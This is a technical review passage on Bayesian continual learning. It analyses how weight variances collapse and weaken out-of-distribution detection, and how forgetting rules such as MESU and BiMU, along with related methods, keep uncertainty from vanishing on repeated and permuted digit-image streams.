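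The level of the scores still matters because users have to choose a threshold. If someone sets the threshold early in training and all the scores then shrink a thousandfold, the detector will flag nothing, even with a perfect ROC AUC. In the method of Cottart and colleagues, the network would also stop learning, because it requests a label and updates its weights only when an uncertainty score reaches a fixed threshold. Cottart and colleagues also try moving the threshold to keep the share of flagged inputs constant. This compensates for the lower scores, but it cannot restore the ranking of the inputs if that has been lost.

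Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticise the ROC AUC because it does not reflect the level of the scores. They simulate detectors that have the same ROC AUC, although some leave a wide gap between the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs and others leave almost none. They also test a real detector, ODIN, on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, ODIN missed 4% of the images from one unfamiliar dataset and 51% of those from another, a set of house numbers. The ROC AUC for the house numbers was 0.90.

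Their alternative, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), averages two error rates over all thresholds from 0 to 1: the share of familiar inputs flagged and the share of unfamiliar inputs missed. This works out as

$$\mathrm{AUTC}=\tfrac12\left(1+\bar s_{\text{familiar}}-\bar s_{\text{unfamiliar}}\right),$$

where the bars mark average scores. Zero is perfect and 0.5 means no separation. Average scores of 0.1 and 0.7 give 0.2, and dividing every score by 100 gives 0.497. The AUTC thus registers a uniform decline that the ROC AUC misses. It does so only on a fixed scale, however. Stretching the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1 at each measurement would hide the decline again.

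### Weights that the data never test

Detection is easiest when unfamiliar inputs rely on weights with no curvature, such as those leading from the blank border pixels of MNIST, because these weights keep their prior variance. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) proves that first-layer weights with independent Gaussian priors also keep their prior variance along any direction in which the training inputs do not vary. When the paper tested this on MNIST with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the sampled first-layer weights matched the prior almost exactly along directions in which the images hardly vary.

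These untested weights remain uncertain. A picture of a shoe that reaches the edge of the frame activates them, and the sampled networks disagree. But the same disagreement makes predictions worse on familiar images with a little noise. On heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, a Bayesian average reached 44% accuracy, compared with 69% for a single conventionally trained network. Izmailov and colleagues therefore propose a prior with little variance in the untested directions. This makes predictions more robust, but by the variance formula it also removes some of the signal that a detector needs.

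Permuted MNIST uses up the reserve. Suppose a tenth of the pixels are blank in every image. The chance that a given input position is blank in three successive random shuffles is then one in 1,000, so on average fewer than one of the 784 positions remains untested after three tasks. Over many more tasks, every position receives about the same mixture of bright and dark pixels. The curvatures even out, and the first-layer variances approach a common value σ². The variance of a hidden unit's total input is then

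$$\sigma^2\sum_i x_i^2,$$

which does not depend on where the bright pixels are. A digit under a new shuffle has exactly the same sum as under a known one, so this part of the uncertainty cannot distinguish them. A clothing picture can still stand out, but only if its sum is larger.

Normalizing the images can shrink the reserve even without shuffling. In *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, Bonnet and colleagues subtract the dataset's average brightness from each pixel and divide by the standard deviation. A blank pixel then enters the network as a constant of about −0.4 instead of zero, so its weight affects every prediction, much as a bias term does, and the data give it some curvature. An exact posterior would still leave most combinations of these weights at their prior, because the data determine only the weights' total effect. A mean-field posterior without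 forgetting narrows each weight separately, as it did with the two equal inputs.

### Estimates from ten draws

Detectors estimate mutual information from a few sampled networks, often ten. For small v, the estimate is proportional to the spread of the networks' outputs, and with ten networks its typical error is a little under half the true value. Because the error shrinks in proportion to the score, a uniform decline does not make the ranking noisier.

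The error matters when the true scores are close together. Suppose a familiar and an unfamiliar image have the same average probability, and each gets ten independent draws. If the unfamiliar image has ten times the output variance, its estimated score is higher 99.9% of the time. If it has only 1.5 times the variance, this falls to 72%, and a hundred draws per image would raise it to 98%. The number of draws therefore matters more when a stream evens out the weight variances.

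Rounding error also makes very small scores unreliable. Mutual information is the difference between two nearly equal entropies, and in the common single-precision format, numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so a score of that size is mostly rounding error. At p = 0.5, this happens once the output variance falls to about 0.0000005.

### Overconfidence in ordinary networks

Without weight variances, a detector in an ordinary network has to use the entropy of a single set of class probabilities, which the network computes from its outputs zₖ with the softmax function:

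$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the outputs. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives the favoured class a probability of 0.88, and a gap of 10 gives it 0.99995. The training loss on a correctly classified image, −log p, keeps falling as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so prolonged training keeps pushing the outputs apart, largely by making the weights bigger.

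The bigger weights also affect unfamiliar images. If a network has no bias terms and its hidden units are ReLUs, which pass on a positive total input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, doubling the last layer's weights doubles every gap, for shoes as well as digits. Doubling the pixel values does the same, so an unfamiliar image with strong features can get a more confident prediction than a real digit.

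If all the gaps grew by the same factor, the entropy ranking would mostly stay the same. If a familiar image's gap grew from 4 to 40 and an unfamiliar image's gap grew from 1 to 10, the unfamiliar image would still have the higher entropy. But the overconfidence that Bonnet and colleagues blame affects only a subset of the output neurons. This uneven growth can change the ranking, because any image that excites one of those neurons gets a low entropy, whether or not it is familiar.

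Extreme confidence can also produce ties. In single precision, a probability within about 0.00000003 of 1 rounds to exactly 1, which happens at a gap of about 18. A detector that scores images by their highest class probability cannot rank them beyond that point. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) gives the usual formula for the ROC AUC, which counts each tied pair as half a success, and a conservative version that counts it as a failure. A network with a confidence of exactly 1 on every image scores 0.5 on the usual version and 0 on the conservative one, so a large difference between the two suggests saturation.

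Bayesian networks can also become overconfident. If the means of their weights grow, p(1 − p) shrinks, and mutual information falls even if the variances stay the same.

### Measuring the weights

The simplest sign of collapse is a falling average σ, which Bonnet and colleagues plot over the course of training. But an average can hide a collapse in a small share of the weights. If σ falls from 0.06 to 0.001 for a tenth of the weights and stays at 0.06 for the rest, the average falls by only 10%, although those weights may be the ones that matter for detection. Their digit network has 39,200 weights in its first layer and 500 in its second, so the average over all the weights would barely change if σ collapsed in the second layer, but a separate average for each layer would show it.

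The scale of σ is also partly arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying the mean and σ of each of a hidden unit's incoming weights and its bias by ten, and dividing those of its outgoing weights by ten, gives exactly the same distribution of predictions. So comparing σ with the size of the mean is safer than comparing σ across networks.

Weight uncertainty and predictive uncertainty can move in opposite directions. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) studies graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items, and places a distribution over the weights of the output layer only. As the share of the data used for training rose from 1% to 20%, the posterior uncertainty of the weights rose from 0.05 to 0.11, but predictive uncertainty fell. The formula for v allows this because the xᵢ are now features computed by the earlier layers, which can lower the output variance by making the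 features small wherever σ is large.

A histogram of σ shows more than an average. *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes* (2018), an earlier paper on the approach behind FOO-VB, gives one for each task of a permuted-digit stream. All weights start with a σ of 0.06. After the first task, many are still near that value and a small fraction are much lower. This fraction grows with every task. The paper takes the weights that still have a large σ as evidence that the posterior does not collapse to a single network. They do show that some variance remains, but a histogram does not identify individual weights, so it cannot show whether the network's outputs on unfamiliar inputs depend on the ones with a large σ.

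For binary weights, Cottart and colleagues plot a histogram of the weights' probabilities of being +1. Peaks near 0 and 1 indicate saturation, but not how severe it is. Weights with λ = 5 and λ = 10 have probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.999999998, so they fall into the same bar, although the second needs twice as much contrary evidence to return to a probability of 0.5. A histogram of λ would show the difference.

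### Measuring the predictions

Average mutual information is closer than σ to what a detector uses. It is most informative when researchers report it separately for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, because a single overall average cannot show whether the gap between the two has closed. Mutual information can fall even if the weight variances do not, because moving p from 0.5 to 0.99 reduces it about as much as cutting the variance of the output z by a factor of 25. Also reporting the variance of z would separate the two causes.

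The variation ratio is a cheaper measure of disagreement. Each of K sampled networks votes for its most probable class, and the ratio is the share of votes that do not go to the winner:

$$\mathrm{VR}=1-\frac{\text{votes for the most popular class}}{K}.$$

If six of ten networks predict 7, three predict 9 and one predicts 2, the variation ratio is 0.4. It can be calculated without entropies, which makes it attractive for the small devices that Cottart and colleagues have in mind.

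The variation ratio counts only votes, so it reacts to shrinking variances differently from mutual information. Suppose the output z has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. About 16% of draws then fall below zero and count as votes for the other class. If the variance falls by a factor of 100, zero is ten standard deviations from the mean and practically no draw falls below it. Most inputs end up tied at a variation ratio of 0, even where mutual information would still rank them. Near the boundary between two classes, however, the variation ratio can stay high while mutual information is close to zero. In the toy example with the small spread, the two networks gave probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495. These count as votes for different classes, so the variation ratio is 0.5, the maximum for two networks.

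Neither measure detects a change in the labels alone. If the images look the same but the correct answers have changed, the sampled networks may all keep predicting the old ones. Cottart and colleagues therefore also compute the share of sampled networks that get the true label wrong, which requires the label.

The ROC AUC measures detection directly, but it must be tracked throughout training, not just at the end of a stream, to show whether detection declined or was poor from the start. The result also depends on the datasets. If the familiar images all come from the latest task, the test doesn't measure whether the network still treats earlier tasks as familiar. Comparisons between methods can also mix different scores. Bonnet and colleagues use epistemic uncertainty for the Bayesian networks and aleatoric uncertainty for the others, so a difference in ROC AUC may come from the score as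 well as the training method.

The way the ROC AUC is calculated can make it depend on the overall level of the scores. Cottart and colleagues compute it from 1,000 thresholds. If 1,000 thresholds were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, scores that had all shrunk below 0.001 would fall between the same two thresholds and count as ties.

Calibration is a different property. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers can check this only on inputs that have a correct class, and a shoe has none among the ten digits. A network can therefore be well calibrated on digits and still classify shoes as digits with high confidence.

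### Networks that have stopped learning

Accuracy on the newest task, measured just after training on it, shows whether a network can still learn. Bonnet and colleagues turn it into a score called memory rigidity resilience, which is one divided by the difference between the accuracies on the first and the latest task. Cottart and colleagues use the best accuracy on any task instead of the first. Both versions exaggerate small differences. A fall from 96% to 91% scores 20, and a fall from 96% to 95.9% scores 1,000. A network that did equally poorly on every task would also score highly, so the accuracies themselves are easier to interpret.

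Backward transfer, which Adel lists among the standard measures of continual learning, is the average change in accuracy on each old task from when the network learned it to the end of the stream. It measures forgetting, so a network that learned nothing scores near zero, which looks almost ideal. In tests by Cottart and colleagues, a binary network at chance accuracy had a backward transfer of −0.0009, while their own method, which was still learning well, had −0.82.

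A failure to learn the newest task also distorts the ROC AUC if that task supplies the familiar images, because the network is then uncertain about them too. The formula for mutual information shows how large the effect can be. In this example, every input has the same output variance, v = 0.1:

| Input | p | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, learned | 0.99 | 0.0005 |
| Familiar, not learned | 0.60 | 0.012 |
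| Unfamiliar | 0.80 | 0.008 |

The unfamiliar input has 16 times the score of the familiar one when the network has learned the task, but a lower score when it has not, even though no variance has changed. Total and aleatoric uncertainty have the same problem, since both are high whenever p is close to one half. Cottart and colleagues leave out the ROC AUC of one near-chance network for this reason. A network with low accuracy can still have a high ROC AUC, however, and one of theirs had an accuracy of 27% and a ROC AUC of 0.99.

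Average mutual information for familiar and unfamiliar inputs can help distinguish collapsed variances from a failure to learn the newest task. If the variances have collapsed, it should be low for both groups. If the network has failed to learn the newest task, it should be higher for familiar inputs than it was on earlier, well-learned tasks. Researchers can also recalculate the ROC AUC after removing the familiar images that the network misclassifies. A large improvement would point to poor learning, but this also removes the hardest familiar images, which raises the ROC AUC somewhat even in a healthy network. Researchers can make the comparison fairer by applying the same selection at every stage of the stream.

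## Updates that forget and so keep variances above zero

Without forgetting, every batch adds precision to a weight and no later step removes any. The most direct remedy is to remove a little old evidence at each update. MESU does this for Gaussian weights and BiMU (Binary Metaplasticity from Uncertainty) does it for binary ones. Bonnet, Hirtzlin and colleagues presented an early version of MESU in a 2023 workshop talk, *Bayesian Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty*. The full derivation is in *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*.

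### Dividing out the oldest batch

MESU aims at a posterior that covers only recent data. If Dₜ is the mini-batch at update t, the target is p(w | D₍ₜ₋ₙ₎, …, Dₜ), where N is the memory window. To get from one target to the next, one multiplies by the likelihood of the new batch and divides by the likelihood of the oldest:

$$p(w\mid D_{t-N},\dots,D_t)\;\propto\;\frac{p(D_t\mid w)}{p(D_{t-N-1}\mid w)}\;p(w\mid D_{t-N-1},\dots,D_{t-1}).$$

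The oldest batch is no longer available, so MESU uses an average in its place. It assumes that all batches in the window have the same likelihood. The likelihood of the oldest one is then the N-th root of the likelihood of the whole window. (Strictly, the window holds N + 1 batches, which makes no difference when N is large.) The likelihood of the whole window is easy to get, because it is the old posterior divided by the prior. Dividing one Gaussian by another subtracts their precisions, so its variance σ_L² satisfies

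$$\frac{1}{\sigma_L^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_{t-1}^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2}.$$

Bonnet and colleagues call this the assumption of equal marginal likelihood, and concede that real tasks may differ in size and complexity. But the N-th root is correct only under a stronger assumption, that every batch favours the same weights equally strongly. A batch's marginal likelihood is a single number averaged over all weight settings, so two batches can have the same value while pulling a weight in opposite directions. The stronger assumption is least true just after a task has changed. With this assumption, the update needs no stored data, and it never removes more precision than the data have contributed, provided the curvatures are not negative.

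### The free energy and a missing factor of two

MESU looks for the Gaussian with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target. Apart from constants, this means minimising

$$\mathcal F_t=\mathrm{KL}(q_t\,\|\,q_{t-1})+C_t+\frac1N\,\mathbb E_{q_t}\!\left[-\frac{(w-\mu_L)^2}{2\sigma_L^2}\right],$$

where Cₜ is the expected loss on the new batch and μ_L is the mean of the window's likelihood. The first two terms are the objective of FOO-VB, and the third does the forgetting. For a draw from qₜ, the average of (w − μ_L)² is (μₜ − μ_L)² + σₜ², so the third term equals

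$$-\frac1N\left[\frac{(\mu_t-\mu_L)^2}{2\sigma_L^2}+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2\sigma_L^2}\right].$$

Bonnet and colleagues print the last fraction without the 2, in the journal article and in the preprint. Taken literally, that would make σ forget twice as fast as μ. The slip carries over into their derivative with respect to σ. With the correct factor, setting that derivative to zero gives

$$-\frac{1}{\sigma_t}+\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_{t-1}^2}+\frac{\partial C_t}{\partial\sigma_t}-\frac{\sigma_t}{N\sigma_L^2}=0.$$

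For a small change Δσ, the first two terms add up to about 2Δσ/σ²₍ₜ₋₁₎. Substituting the expression for σ_L and dropping the time index on the right gives the update for the spread, and the same steps give the one for the mean:

$$\Delta\sigma=-\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\frac{\partial C_t}{\partial\sigma}+\frac{\sigma}{2N\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2}\left(\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2-\sigma^2\right),$$

$$\Delta\mu=-\sigma^2\frac{\partial C_t}{\partial\mu}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2}\left(\mu_{\text{prior}}-\mu\right).$$

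These are exactly the published rules. The uncorrected free energy would have given N instead of 2N in the forgetting term for σ, so the mistake is only in the intermediate formulas and does not affect the digit experiments, which used the final rules.

The first term in each rule is the update without forgetting. The second term widens σ whenever it is below its prior value and pulls μ toward the prior mean. The pull on μ is proportional to σ², so a weight that the data determine precisely moves back slowly. The rule for σ is safe only for small steps, because the first term alone can make σ negative if Hσ² exceeds 2. The square-root formula of FOO-VB cannot make σ negative. Cottart and colleagues capped the gradients when they ran MESU.

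### What the window amounts to

The small-step approximation is unnecessary for a parabolic loss, where ∂C/∂σ is Hσ. Dividing the condition above by σₜ and writing P for the precision gives

$$P_t=\left(1-\frac1N\right)P_{t-1}+H+\frac{1}{N\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2}.$$

Each update keeps all but an N-th of the old precision, adds the curvature of the new batch, and puts back an N-th of the prior's precision. If training starts from the prior, then after many updates

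$$P_t=\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2}+H_t+\left(1-\tfrac1N\right)H_{t-1}+\left(1-\tfrac1N\right)^2H_{t-2}+\dots$$

The prior always counts exactly once, but the evidence from each batch fades exponentially because every update removes an N-th of all the evidence, including the newest. A batch from N updates ago still counts for 37% of its original value, and one from 3N updates ago for 5%. The update therefore lacks the sharp edge of the target's window.

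With constant curvature, the faded evidence adds up to NH, and the variance settles at

$$\sigma_\infty^2=\frac{1}{NH+1/\sigma_{\text{prior}}^2}.$$

Bonnet and colleagues obtain the same limit from a differential equation for σ. In the running example, with a prior variance of 1, H = 0.01 and N = 1,000, the limit is 1/11, or about 0.091.

| Updates | Variance without forgetting | Variance with N = 1,000 |
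|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.0099 | 0.091 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.091 |

The limit is the variance that a weight without forgetting has after N updates. MESU holds the weight there permanently.

Forgetting also lets a variance recover. Suppose the input to this weight stays at zero, so that H drops to zero. Without forgetting, the variance would not change. With N = 1,000, it rises from 0.091 to 0.21 after 1,000 more updates and to 0.94 after 5,000. Even a variance that had collapsed to 0.0001 would reach 0.5 after about 9,200 updates.

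N counts mini-batches, not tasks. Bonnet and colleagues present one image at a time, so their setting of 300,000 for Permuted MNIST corresponds to five tasks of 60,000 images. In some other experiments they also multiply the update for σ by a learning rate, which changes the meaning of N. Their tests on small colour photographs use N = 500,000 and a learning rate of 66, and by their formula σ then settles on a timescale of about 7,600 updates. The multiplier speeds up learning and forgetting equally, so the limit of the variance is unchanged. But each batch counts many times over and then fades quickly, so the variance is as small as 500,000 batches would justify even though the evidence behind it comes from the last several thousand.

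### Forgetting for binary weights

Cottart and colleagues apply the same truncated posterior to weights that are −1 or +1. They write the objective as

$$\left(1-\tfrac1N\right)\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_{t-1})+\tfrac1N\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\mathcal L,$$

where p is the prior and 𝓛 is the expected loss on the new batch. This form shows the two pulls directly, one toward the last posterior and one toward the prior. It also offers a second check on the factor of two, since inserting Gaussians gives the precision formula above.

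For a binary weight with parameter λ, the derivative of KL(q ‖ q′) with respect to λ is (λ − λ′)/cosh²(λ). Setting the derivative of the whole objective to zero therefore gives

$$\lambda_t=\left(1-\tfrac1N\right)\lambda_{t-1}+\tfrac1N\lambda_{\text{prior}}-\cosh^2(\lambda_t)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\lambda_t}.$$

The last term is the gradient with respect to the weight's mean, tanh(λ). The update has the same form as the rule for Gaussian precisions, with λ in place of P, and the pull toward the prior has the same relative strength however large λ becomes.

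Even with a finite N, a binary weight's variance can become too small to be useful. If each batch raises λ by 0.01, as in the earlier binary example, and the prior is at zero, λ settles at 0.01N. For N = 100, λ is 1 and the variance is 0.42. For N = 1,000, λ is 10 and the variance is about 0.000000008. Making the window ten times longer divides a Gaussian weight's variance by at most ten, but it can saturate a binary weight, leaving almost no variance.

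The formula also has the unknown λₜ on both sides. Cottart and colleagues expand the last term around the old value, writing g for ∂𝓛/∂λ there, and get

$$\lambda_t=\lambda_{t-1}-\eta\left[g+\frac{\lambda_{t-1}-\lambda_{\text{prior}}}{N\cosh^2(\lambda_{t-1})}\right].$$

In the exact expansion, the step size η depends on the second derivative of the loss. MESU can estimate curvature from the gradient with respect to σ, but a binary weight has no separate spread to differentiate. BiMU replaces the second derivative with 1/α_max + 2|g|, which gives

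$$\frac1\eta=\frac{1}{\cosh^2(\lambda_{t-1})}+2\tanh(\lambda_{t-1})\,g+2|g|+\frac{1}{\alpha_{\max}}.$$

The right-hand side is at least 1/α_max, so no step size exceeds α_max. The two terms in g make the step size depend on whether the gradient favours or opposes the weight's current sign. With λ = 3, α_max = 1 and a gradient of size 0.5, η is 0.99 if the gradient favours the sign, because the two terms nearly cancel, and 0.33 if it opposes the sign, because they add up. The step size is therefore about three times as large when the update consolidates the weight as when it weakens it.

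### Preventing saturation and reversing it

The bound on the step size weakens forgetting for saturated weights. The pull toward the prior contains the factor 1/cosh²(λ), which is tiny for these weights. In the exact condition, dividing by the same factor cancels it. In BiMU, the divisor never falls below 1/α_max, so the factor remains. The table gives the change in λ per update from forgetting alone, with N = 1,000, α_max = 1 and a prior at zero.

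| λ | Exact condition | BiMU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.00003 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.0000009 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.00000000008 |

Lowering λ from 5 to 4 without help from new data takes about 220 updates under the exact condition and about 510,000 under BiMU. Cottart and colleagues note that the pull vanishes for large λ, and describe the mechanism mainly as a way to prevent runaway growth.

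BiMU guards against saturation because the same factor also slows the updates that come from the data. If every batch favours +1 with a constant gradient of 0.01 with respect to the weight's mean, λ goes from 0 to 3 in about 360 updates under the exact condition and about 7,000 under BiMU. λ approaches 10 under both rules, but ever more slowly under BiMU. A network trained with BiMU from the start can therefore stay out of saturation for a very long time, though much of that delay comes from the step size and not from forgetting. Switching to BiMU would do little for a network that is already saturated, for instance one trained with another rule.

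The version that Cottart and colleagues ran has three more tuned constants, which scale the gradient, the loss and the divergence terms, so N alone does not give the length of the memory. On their stream of permuted digits, shown one image at a time, N was 700, about 1% of a task, but the other constants made the memory much longer. Data and prior were balanced as in the derived rule with N at about 147,000. Forgetting had a timescale of roughly 80,000 images for an undecided weight and over a million for one at λ = 2.

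### Discounting with no prior to return to

Other methods had discounted old evidence before MESU. Original EWC keeps a separate penalty for every task. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, replaced these with a single penalty centred on the latest weights, in a variant called Online EWC. After each task, its stiffness changes by

$$F^*_t=\gamma F^*_{t-1}+F_t,\qquad \gamma<1.$$

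Their first reason for the decay factor γ was that tasks may return, and when one does, the method should remove part of its earlier contribution before adding the new one. They also wanted old tasks to fade gracefully, because a network of fixed size has to make room for new ones. They normalise each task's stiffness so that no task dominates the sum. This enforces equal evidence from every task, which MESU assumes.

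If all tasks have the same stiffness F, the total settles at F/(1 − γ), so γ = 1 − 1/N gives a memory of N tasks. Bonnet and colleagues set γ to 0.2 in their comparison, which gives a memory of 1.25 tasks, and Cottart and colleagues used 0.7, which gives 3.3. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) uses the same formula without decay (γ = 1), so the stiffness grows with every task.

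The formula lacks MESU's last term, which restores the prior, so if a weight stops mattering, its stiffness decays to zero. This is harmless in Online EWC because the weight just becomes free to move and the method never samples from a distribution.

It is more serious in recursive least squares, the standard engineering method for tracking a linear model as data arrive. With a forgetting factor φ, the precision of a single coefficient with input x follows

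$$P_t=\varphi P_{t-1}+\frac{x_t^2}{\text{noise variance}}.$$

With φ = 0.999, a noise variance of 100 and an input of 1, H is 0.01 as before, and the precision settles at 10. If the input then stays at zero for 10,000 updates, the precision falls to 0.00045 and the variance rises to about 2,200. When the input returns, the first noisy observation moves the coefficient 96% of the way to the value that fits that observation exactly. Engineers call this failure wind-up. With MESU's extra term, the variance would have returned to the prior value of 1, and the same observation would have moved the coefficient 1% of the way.

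In a sampled network, wind-up would spoil predictions as well as learning. Different draws would give very different outputs for any input that used a weight with a variance of 2,200, even if the input was familiar before the weight fell idle. Variances therefore need an upper limit, as well as having to stay above zero to be useful for detection.

### Tempered likelihoods and drifting weights

Kurle, Cseke and colleagues (2020), in *Continual Learning with Bayesian Neural Networks for Non-Stationary Data*, combine a forgetting step with a small memory of raw data. Bonnet and colleagues describe the forgetting as an exponentially decaying weight on past likelihoods, also called tempering. With a decay of 1 − 1/N per update, such a posterior has the form

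$$p(w)\prod_{k\ge0}p(D_{t-k}\mid w)^{(1-1/N)^k}.$$

Like this method, MESU only gradually reduces the weight of old evidence once it has replaced the oldest batch with an average one, and for Gaussian likelihoods the two methods' posteriors are identical. Bonnet and colleagues contrast the two, saying that MESU drops obsolete tasks altogether, but the precision formula does not support that contrast.

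The stored data represent the likelihood terms that a diagonal Gaussian approximates badly, so they can retain information that MESU loses no matter how large N is. Bonnet and colleagues suggest adding such a store to MESU for rare but critical examples, where replay is allowed.

Kurle and colleagues also propose a diffusion process, which assumes that the true weights drift over time. The simplest form adds a constant to each variance at every update. Unless something also pulls the weights back toward the prior, an idle weight's variance grows without limit, though more slowly than in wind-up.

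A model of biological synapses by Aitchison and colleagues, which Bonnet and colleagues compare with MESU, avoids this by moving the variance toward its prior value at a fixed rate. When matched to N = 1,000 near the prior, it would return a variance of 0.0001 to 0.5 in about 700 updates without data, compared with 9,200 for MESU. At H = 0.01, however, its variance settles at 0.27 instead of MESU's 0.091, so important weights stay noisier and forget sooner.

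### A smaller weight on the divergence

It might seem that one could get the same effect by weakening the term that ties each posterior to the last one. Loo, Swaroop and Turner (2020), in *Generalized Variational Continual Learning*, do weaken it, and the posterior becomes narrower. Their method, GVCL, multiplies the divergence in VCL by a factor β below 1. For one weight and a parabolic loss, the part of the objective that contains σ is

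$$\tfrac12H\sigma^2+\beta\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma_{\text{old}}^2}-\log\sigma\right),$$

and its minimum is at

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_{\text{old}}^2}+\frac{H}{\beta}.$$

The update keeps all of the old precision and counts the new data 1/β times. Loo and colleagues use β between 0.05 and 0.2, so they count their data five to twenty times. In the running example with β = 0.1, the variance after 100 updates is 0.091 instead of 0.5.

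The reason is the term −log σ, the only one that favors a wide distribution. GVCL weakens this term along with the tie to the old posterior. MESU and BiMU instead move a share of 1/N of the weight from the old posterior to the prior, so the two weights still add up to one and −log σ keeps its full strength.

As β approaches zero, the GVCL posterior collapses to a point and GVCL becomes Online EWC. Loo and colleagues accept this because their aim is accuracy and they find that practical values of β leave some uncertainty. They also describe an extra tempering step that widens the posterior again at prediction time. They tried a decay factor like Online EWC's γ, but it did not improve performance.

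They also describe how variances can stay high and be useless. In VCL, the weights leading into a hidden unit often return to their prior, where they add noise. Training then switches the unit off by making its bias strongly negative, and the bias has such a small variance that later tasks cannot switch the unit on again. The incoming weights keep the full prior variance and would look uncertain in a plot of average σ, but the predictions no longer depend on them, so they contribute nothing to disagreement between sampled networks.

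### A variance set by the user

Forgetting discards evidence whether or not it is still valid. If the running example's million batches all come from one unchanging source, the correct variance is 0.0001, but MESU gives 0.091, about 900 times too large. For a weight that the data determine well, the variance levels off at roughly 1/(NH), so doubling N halves it. Whoever sets N therefore also sets the overall level of uncertainty, and more data will not correct it.

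The data still determine, through H, which weights are more certain than others, but N also affects how clearly they differ. In the earlier comparison, the rarely used weight (H = 0.0001) has twice the variance of the other (H = 0.01) at N = 100, ten times at N = 1,000 and fifty times at N = 10,000. A short window keeps all variances high and close to the prior, which weakens the contrast that detection relies on. By this calculation alone, an infinite window would be best for detection.

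Forgetting is justified only when accumulated evidence is misleading, as it can be when training repeats the same data. Bonnet and colleagues set N to 180,000 for their 1,000 passes over MNIST. Old evidence then fades enough that MESU counts each image three times instead of 1,000. Setting N to 60,000 would count each image once. For a fixed dataset, N therefore has a principled value, the number of distinct batches.

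The other situation is a changing world, where old evidence becomes less relevant. In the earlier example, a weight's best value jumps from −1 to +1 after 10,000 batches. With N = 1,000 and a prior mean of 0, MESU then brings the mean to 0 in about 700 batches and to 0.8 in about 2,800, compared with 10,000 and 90,000 without forgetting. The mean never exceeds 0.91, because the prior keeps pulling it toward 0. A small variance based on the first 10,000 batches would express confidence in a value that is no longer correct, so MESU's larger variance is more accurate in this case.

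This reply justifies some forgetting but no particular amount. The right N depends on how fast the world changes, which MESU cannot estimate. The MESU paper uses five tasks' worth for a small network and reports that wider networks do better with longer windows. In practice, then, N also reflects how much a network can hold, which has no bearing on how long evidence stays valid. MESU also applies the same N to every weight, although some of what a network learns may stay true for years and some for a day.

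Each update also causes forgetting, even when the data hasn't changed. Once the camera in the empty room has supplied N nearly identical frames, they make up 63% of the evidence in memory, and everything learned before keeps only 37% of its earlier weight. BiMU can reduce this problem when it runs with its uncertainty threshold, because it then makes no update, and so forgets nothing, on frames where the sampled networks agree.

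Forgetting keeps the variances from shrinking toward zero, but it does not correct the errors of the mean-field approximation, which ignores correlations between weights. In the example of two inputs that were always equal in training, MESU with N = 1,000 gives each weight a variance of 0.091. The output variance is therefore 0.18 for both the familiar input (1, 1) and the unfamiliar input (1, −1). A posterior with the same window that included the correlation between the weights would give 0.095 for the familiar input and 2 for the unfamiliar one.

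## Experiments on repeated and permuted digit images

The main tests of vanishing uncertainty over long training use small networks trained on handwritten digits, with either the same images repeated many times or a long sequence of tasks with permuted images.

### A thousand passes over MNIST

In *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, Bonnet and colleagues trained several kinds of network on ordinary MNIST for 1,000 passes, one image at a time, for a total of 60 million updates from 60,000 different images. They tracked detection throughout, along with the average σ of the Bayesian networks, and ran each method five times with different random seeds.

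MESU had a memory window of 180,000 images, or three passes. Its average σ did not collapse, and its ROC AUC stayed close to 1. In FOO-VB Diagonal, σ collapsed and the uncertainty no longer distinguished the two kinds of image. Detection also failed in ordinary networks, which have no σ, whether they were trained with plain gradient descent or EWC.

A second MESU run serves as a control with almost no forgetting. Its window, N = 10¹⁵, removes less than a ten-millionth of the old evidence over 60 million updates. The run's results matched those of FOO-VB Diagonal. The two MESU runs use the same rule with different values of N, which is good evidence that forgetting kept both σ and the ROC AUC up. The task also never changes, so a failure to learn new tasks cannot explain the poor detection.

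Forgetting also acts on the means. When a weight's variance is near its prior value, MESU's pull toward the prior shrinks the mean by about 28% per pass unless the data counteract this. The effect is like weight decay, which keeps the weights of ordinary networks small and so keeps the networks from becoming overconfident. Overconfident predictions lower mutual information even when σ stays the same, so part of MESU's advantage could come from its means. The comparison does not include a run of plain gradient descent with a matching amount of weight decay, which would have tested this.

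The article's text and figure caption differ on two details of this experiment. The text gives Permuted MNIST as the unfamiliar data, while the caption gives Fashion-MNIST. The caption is probably right, because it adds that the procedure is the same as in the 200-task experiment, which used Fashion-MNIST. The text also refers to Online EWC, while the caption refers to EWC Stream, a variant that treats every image as a separate task. The caption makes more sense here too, because Online EWC adds its penalty when a task ends, so on a single endless task it would be identical to plain gradient descent.

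### A longer run without a collapse

This result seems to contradict that of Zeno and colleagues, who trained FOO-VB Diagonal on MNIST for 5,000 passes and saw no collapse. The histogram of σ converged, the training loss settled at a low value, and test accuracy did not drop.

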